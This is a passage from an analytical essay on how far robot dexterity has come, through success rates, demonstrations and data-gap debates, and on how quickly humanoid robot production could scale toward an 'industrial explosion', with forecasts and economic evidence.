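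| ByteDance's GR-RL (China) | Threading shoelaces | 83% | A fifth of human | Not shown |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Figure's household results, because folding one napkin is a much shorter job than collecting 14 toys. Still, the robots that score above 99% mostly handle uniform items or work in surroundings that engineers can control. Speed matters less than it seems, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people would mind if their laundry took all afternoon while they were out.

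Skills can now carry over from one robot body to another. Running Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, although the company had never collected folding data on that robot. According to the company, experienced human operators did about equally well on their first try at folding shirts by steering the same robot. This suggests some of the remaining failures come from the robot's grippers and sensors rather than the model. The result doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands.

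Longer and more varied jobs often have no success rate to report because no robot has completed them. Rivière and Denain put cooking simple meals and assembling IKEA furniture in their lowest category, early research. In the best furniture demonstration they found, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. This falls short of building a model car, the task in Metaculus's AGI question.

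### Demonstrations and remote control

A video can show that a robot did a task once, but not how many attempts it took or whether a person was controlling it. Rivière and Denain found demonstration videos that had been sped up as much as tenfold. MindOn, a Chinese company, had a Unitree G1 humanoid water plants at more than half of human speed, but the robot poured some water onto the leaves and floor. Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into a bin, but it did this in a training warehouse and didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin or tie it.

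The American company 1X showed its NEO humanoid watering plants too, apparently under human control. Market Business News reports that owners will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. That could make NEO useful sooner, but a chore done with an operator's help is poor evidence of what the robot can do alone.

Google DeepMind's recent robotics results are mainly demonstrations. In July, its Gemini Robotics 2 model controlled a humanoid called Apollo 2 as it picked up a watering can, walked to some shelves and put the can in a bin. *Gemini Robotics 2* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the model also tied knots and sealed a zip-lock bag, using a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 ways. DeepMind said that speed and precision still needed work, and *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) judged that dexterity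 "still lags." In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor with better dexterity, reliability and safety. These claims are encouraging, but they can't be compared with Figure's 56%.

### Can a robot learn dexterity by watching?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. In September 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued roughly as follows:

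1. Learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to capture the right signals. Speech recognition, for instance, built on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound a listener needs.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.
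3. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.
4. Video of people's hands therefore leaves out much of what a robot needs to learn.

Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches and took about four times as long.

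He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, any time within decades.

The Helix 2.5 results count against the idea that video teaches robots nothing useful about handling objects. But they barely test Brooks's main point, because Figure chose chores that don't need much touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already noted that a robot can fold towels by sight, with a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimeters. Figure's rule allowed an inch (about 2.5 centimeters).

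Holson has also proposed a "robot Olympics" of harder everyday tasks, such as using a key or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Physical Intelligence attempted several and succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Its robot turned a key in a lock, which Holson considered extremely hard without force sensing. But it took about five times as long as a person and had probably trained on that lock. CATL's work with battery connectors is a better counterexample, since the connectors hang from floppy cables and the company reports that its robots match human speed. If that work proves profitable, Brooks's ten-year estimate was wrong.

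The match experiment also supports Brooks's case less clearly than he suggests. The woman lit the match, and a robot that took four times as long as a person could still be useful. But she had a lifetime of practice with normal feeling in her fingertips, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

Brooks makes a good case that video alone is not enough, but it doesn't follow that human-level hands are decades away. Companies can add touch sensing, and Figure's current robot already has sensors in its fingertips. MIT researchers have built a device that attaches a touch-sensing robot hand alongside a person's hand, so the robot hand records contact while the person works. Brooks also has a commercial stake in the argument, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why he bothers with them when humanoids will soon take over.

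### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about the amount of data. His *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The biggest dataset of remotely controlled robots held about one year of data and took just under a year to collect, so matching that amount at the same pace would take about 100,000 years.

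Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but questions how soon. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who believe humanoids could perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

The pace of video collection can increase, and it already has. Figure's Index grows by 35 minutes of video per second, or 2,100 years of video per year. Collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 48 years at that rate, or less than six if Figure doubled the rate each year.

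However, Goldberg was counting video paired with the robot's motor commands, whereas Index contains video of people. He considers recovering exact finger movements from ordinary video a major unsolved problem. The jump from 9% to 56% shows that a robot can still benefit from such video, but not how many hours of it are worth one hour of robot data. It is also unknown whether robots need 100,000 years of data, and a robot that folds laundry doesn't need most of what is on the internet.

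Goldberg's remedy is to give robots narrow jobs, use conventional engineering wherever learning isn't reliable enough, and collect data as the robots work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but nearly all of it concerns packages. Physical Intelligence is trying to get more varied data by letting other companies train its models for their own robots, including a wheel loader in Utah and machines in kitchens and warehouses. In a January interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg still considered the shortage of data the main reason robotics had not had its "ChatGPT moment."

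### Does better reasoning help with hands?

If AI becomes superhuman at science and mathematics, robots would get better at planning, which can matter a great deal. When Physical Intelligence had a robot running its π0.7 model cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time with human guidance, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The robot could make the necessary movements but usually couldn't choose the right order without help. A better reasoning model could presumably replace the person giving instructions. DeepMind already uses a separate model to plan long jobs.

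The air fryer may have been less new to π0.7 than it seemed. The Decoder found that the training data included a very similar task, in which a different robot opened an air fryer and put a bottle inside. But that mostly matters for judging how well the model generalizes. The gap between 5% and 95% remains, and the robot's hands can't explain it because they were the same in both cases.

The movements themselves, however, don't seem to depend on the kind of general knowledge a chatbot has. Helix 02 started from a model that had already learned from images and text. Figure trained the newer Helix 2.5 from scratch on human behavior, and it did better. A large reasoning model is also too slow to correct a slipping grip 200 times a second.

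General AI could still indirectly help robots use their hands by designing better touch sensors, writing more accurate simulators or choosing which demonstrations to collect. The smaller networks that control the fingers would then learn faster, but no one knows how much faster, because engineers would still have to build the sensors and test the results on real objects.

### Forecasts for robots

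LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI leaves out physical work, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about in a separate round of questions. LEAP also gave its panelists scenarios for 2030. Even the slowest seems to have included robots that could do ordinary household chores, so panelists who expected less had no scenario that matched their view. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, thought a general-purpose humanoid for chores was about a decade away, around 2035.

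Forecasters are more hopeful about a different milestone. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 of them gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Learning a task is much easier than doing it reliably. Helix 2.5 learned partly from video, but it left at least one toy on the floor in most of the living rooms it tidied.

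## How quickly could capable robots be built and put to work?

If robots could do most manual work, companies could probably be building several million humanoids a year within about three years. Reaching a billion would take roughly a decade, even if production kept doubling every year. Some researchers expect faster growth because robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. Others expect much slower change because employers have to rebuild workplaces and meet safety rules, and because customers sometimes want a person to do the work.

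### Robots that build more robots

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) divides the growth into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It might watch through a new plumber's camera, for example, and tell her which pipe to cut. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. With today's physical technology, robots and their factories could then build a complete copy of themselves about once a year.
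3. Extremely small machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

Better instructions alone seem unlikely to produce the tenfold gain in the first stage, since the plumber still has only two hands. Much of that gain would have to come from AI designing better tools and factories.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar doubling time for the second stage from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Suppose a machine shop and its suppliers can make a copy of everything they own in a year. Today the second shop would stand empty because nobody could staff it. If robots did the work, the shop and its suppliers could build more robots too, so there would be two shops after one year and four after two.

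Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If half the output went to people instead of new factories, doubling would take 20 months, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make it closer to two years. Elsewhere in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for cheaper machines and redesigned production, which lowers his central estimate to between four and eight months. He calls that part a "grab bag" of effects, each with its own uncertainties.

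All these figures are for an economy that already runs on robots. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because robots and the machine tools for making them will be scarce. He also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot well, which is far from certain for work that needs skilled hands. Someone who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." That seems right, since the tables don't show whether the robots will work.

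### How many robots are there now?

Factories used about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Most are arms that repeat a programmed job, such as welding car doors. In November, IFR (2026) put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has the highest rate, at 1,066, or about one robot for every nine employees.

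The table combines IFR's figures for industrial and service robots with estimates for the other types from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. Some categories overlap.

| Type of robot | Built, sold or installed in 2025 | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | Doubling every 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | Doubling every 10 months |
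| Professional service robots, such as warehouse carriers | Almost 250,000 | Up 24% in a year |
| Industrial robots | Over 600,000 | Up 11% in a year |
| Drones | About 16 million | Doubling every 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | Doubling every 3.5 years |

Counts of humanoid robots vary a lot. For 2025, the research firm Omdia put the number at more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). IFR counted about 7,000, excluding consumer and military models (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). For the first half of 2026, one research firm counted 19,100 worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory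 push*, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 for the same period and forecasts more than 50,000 for the whole year. On Counterpoint's figures, companies will have shipped roughly 70,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, including those from 2025 and a few earlier ones.

Most of the humanoid robots being shipped don't do productive work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from theme parks, shops and other public places, and factory and warehouse projects were still in trials (IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026)). IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that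 carmakers were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants.

Robot prices are already low. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell the full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This assumes the robot works as fast as the person. At a fifth of human speed, which is typical of robots folding laundry, it would take about 30 weeks, and longer after counting the cost of repairs and of someone to fix its mistakes.

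Nobody knows how long humanoids last in regular use, since most are less than two years old. Industrial robots often last more than a decade. Factories installed over 600,000 of them in 2025 and the number in use grew by about 410,000, so only about 190,000 left service, or 4% of the total. A shorter life would matter less during rapid growth. If the number of humanoids doubled every year and each lasted three years, replacing the worn-out ones would take only an eighth of production.

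### From 100,000 robots to a billion

A billion robots would be enough to do a large share of the world's physical work, if each could replace at least one person. Starting from 100,000, somewhat more than exist today, the number has to double 13.3 times:

number of doublings = log₂(1,000,000,000 / 100,000) = 13.3

If the number of robots doubles every year from the end of 2026, it would reach a billion in just over 13 years, in early 2040. If it doubles every three months, that would take 3.3 years, until early 2030.

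The last doubling is by far the hardest, because it means building 500 million robots in a year or in three months. The table compares this with current supplies, using Denain and Rivière's component counts and assuming that each robot weighs 60 kilograms, mostly metal, and has a two-kilowatt-hour battery.

| Needed during the last doubling | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
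| Robots built, per year | 500 million | 2 billion |
| Servo motors | 110 times today's output | 440 times |
| Planetary reducers | 1,000 times today's output | 4,000 times |
| Batteries | Half of today's output | Twice today's output |
| Metal, compared with world steel output | Under 2% | About 6% |

Supplies of metal and batteries look manageable. The worst shortage would be of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy arm. Today's supply would cover only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. Reducers don't require the clean rooms that computer chips do, and Denain and Rivière think makers could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. Their estimate is for robots with fairly simple hands, though. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot could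 need at least three times as many reducers. Robots that can do delicate manual work may therefore be the slowest to mass-produce.

Running a billion robots at an average of 300 watts each would take 300 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the electricity the world generates now. The factories, mines and data centers that support them would need much more. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, which is slower than he expects the robot sector to grow.

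Factories also take time to build. In China, a company in a hurry can build one in six to nine months, while a new plant in the West usually takes at least two years. Denain and Rivière estimate that building 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 500 million a year would require about 1,000. If output had to double every three months, it would have to grow four- to eightfold while a Chinese factory was under construction. Companies would have to start building factories before anyone could supply parts for the robots they would make, unless robots made construction much faster.

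The fastest industrial expansions on record fall between doubling every year and doubling every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. During the Second World War, US tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every five and a half months, and fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year. The US synthetic rubber industry grew about 4.7-fold a year from almost nothing. But the wartime programs lasted only a few years, while thirteen yearly doublings would take thirteen years of sustained growth. Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks.

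Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, with ordinary engineers still running the factories. They think that by the end of 2030, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If output then doubled every year from the higher range, the total would pass a billion in 2037 or 2038, ignoring robots that wear out. They leave out robots building robots, which would bring that date forward.

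Market forecasts don't assume such a breakthrough. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects shipments of 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Even these forecasts imply that yearly shipments will double every 13 or 14 months until 2030, so doubling about once a year doesn't require an industrial explosion while the numbers are small.

### Why capable robots might spread slowly

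The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology." They compare AI to electricity and distinguish what a technology can do from how fast people adopt it. In their view, adoption can go only as fast as people, companies and institutions change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors at first because they put them into buildings designed for steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged production around the motors.

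Binder replies that delays of this kind postpone an industrial explosion but don't prevent it. He expects capable AI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, and points out that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. That comparison fits software better than robots, since no one had to build a machine for each new ChatGPT user. Humanoids have one advantage over electric motors, because they can use stairs, doors and tools made for people. But employers will probably still have to rearrange their buildings to get the largest savings, as the factory owners did.

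Employers are planning large-scale automation, but mostly with older kinds of machines. Toyota calculates that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, costing about $6.4 billion a year, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). Most would be conventional industrial equipment, some of it replacing old machinery. Toyota has not approved a budget.

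Safety rules can slow adoption too. Unlike a robot arm in a cage, a humanoid that loses power might fall on a coworker. Industry standards set safety and durability levels for factory robots, and humanoids also have to compete with ordinary automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*.

Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but not stop it, because factories would move to countries that allow robots, and those countries would get rich. The United States provided a small test in late July 2026, when it banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and parts on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, with estimates of their share in the first half of 2026 ranging from 77.9%,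 in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), to 97%. The ban will probably slow adoption in the United States, but it does little to stop China from building more, as Binder would predict. His argument is weaker if the major powers agree on limits, although he doubts they could enforce them everywhere.

For some jobs, customers may prefer a person however good the machine is. Binder accepts that people might want human babysitters and singers, but says this would not stop factories from multiplying. He is right about physical output, because factories don't depend on those services. But if manufactured goods became almost free, people would spend more of their income on human services, and GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of machines.

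### How the last tasks limit output

Physical production, like AI research, can speed up only so much while people still have to do part of the work. Suppose a town has 100 builders who each work 2,000 hours a year, and a house takes 1,000 hours of labor. They build 200 houses a year. Robots then take over everything except the wiring, which takes 50 hours per house. If all 100 builders switch to wiring, they have 200,000 hours for it, enough for 4,000 houses a year. Output can rise 20-fold and no further, however many robots the town buys. In general:

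maximum increase in output = 1 / share of labor that people still have to do

Binder uses the same 20-fold limit to argue that bottlenecks matter less than they seem. At one doubling a year, output would take more than four years to reach the limit, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

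However, the example assumes that any builder can do the wiring. If the town has only five electricians, and wiring 200 houses already takes all 10,000 of their working hours, robots that do everything else wouldn't add any houses until more people learned the trade. An AI that coaches new electricians through a headset would shorten the training, so the first stage of Forethought's scenario could help with the second. The argument also depends on the last tasks becoming easy to automate within a few years. There is no strong reason to expect that, since the tasks left until last would be the hard ones.

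### Jobs and growth so far

AI software needs no new factories, and millions of workers already use it, yet in 2026 its effects on total employment were still hard to detect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reviews the conflicting research on young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers. A study of Danish workers found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else might be responsible. Other US research found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

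In the 2025 study, wages rose in the exposed jobs even as young people's employment fell, which would make sense if companies were hiring fewer but more experienced workers. There is good evidence that young people in some occupations are having a harder time, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for their forecasts. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year, above the usual medium-term forecast of 2.0%. The economists on average gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but still expected modest growth because of slow adoption, an aging population, a lack of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

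The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people do. Even then, economists forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts across the survey attributed about half of that decline, around 10 million jobs, to AI.

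An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while Binder's automated economy doubles in one. Part of the gap arises because he counts physical goods and the economists forecast GDP. The scenario also describes robots that can "assist," which is less than replacing every worker, and respondents were free to assume that companies would adopt them slowly. But Binder fairly complains that many economists leave out the possibility that the workforce itself can be manufactured. Those who do model it can get very different results. Karger and colleagues cite one model in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, and a review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they differed on what highly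 capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differed on how soon it would arrive.
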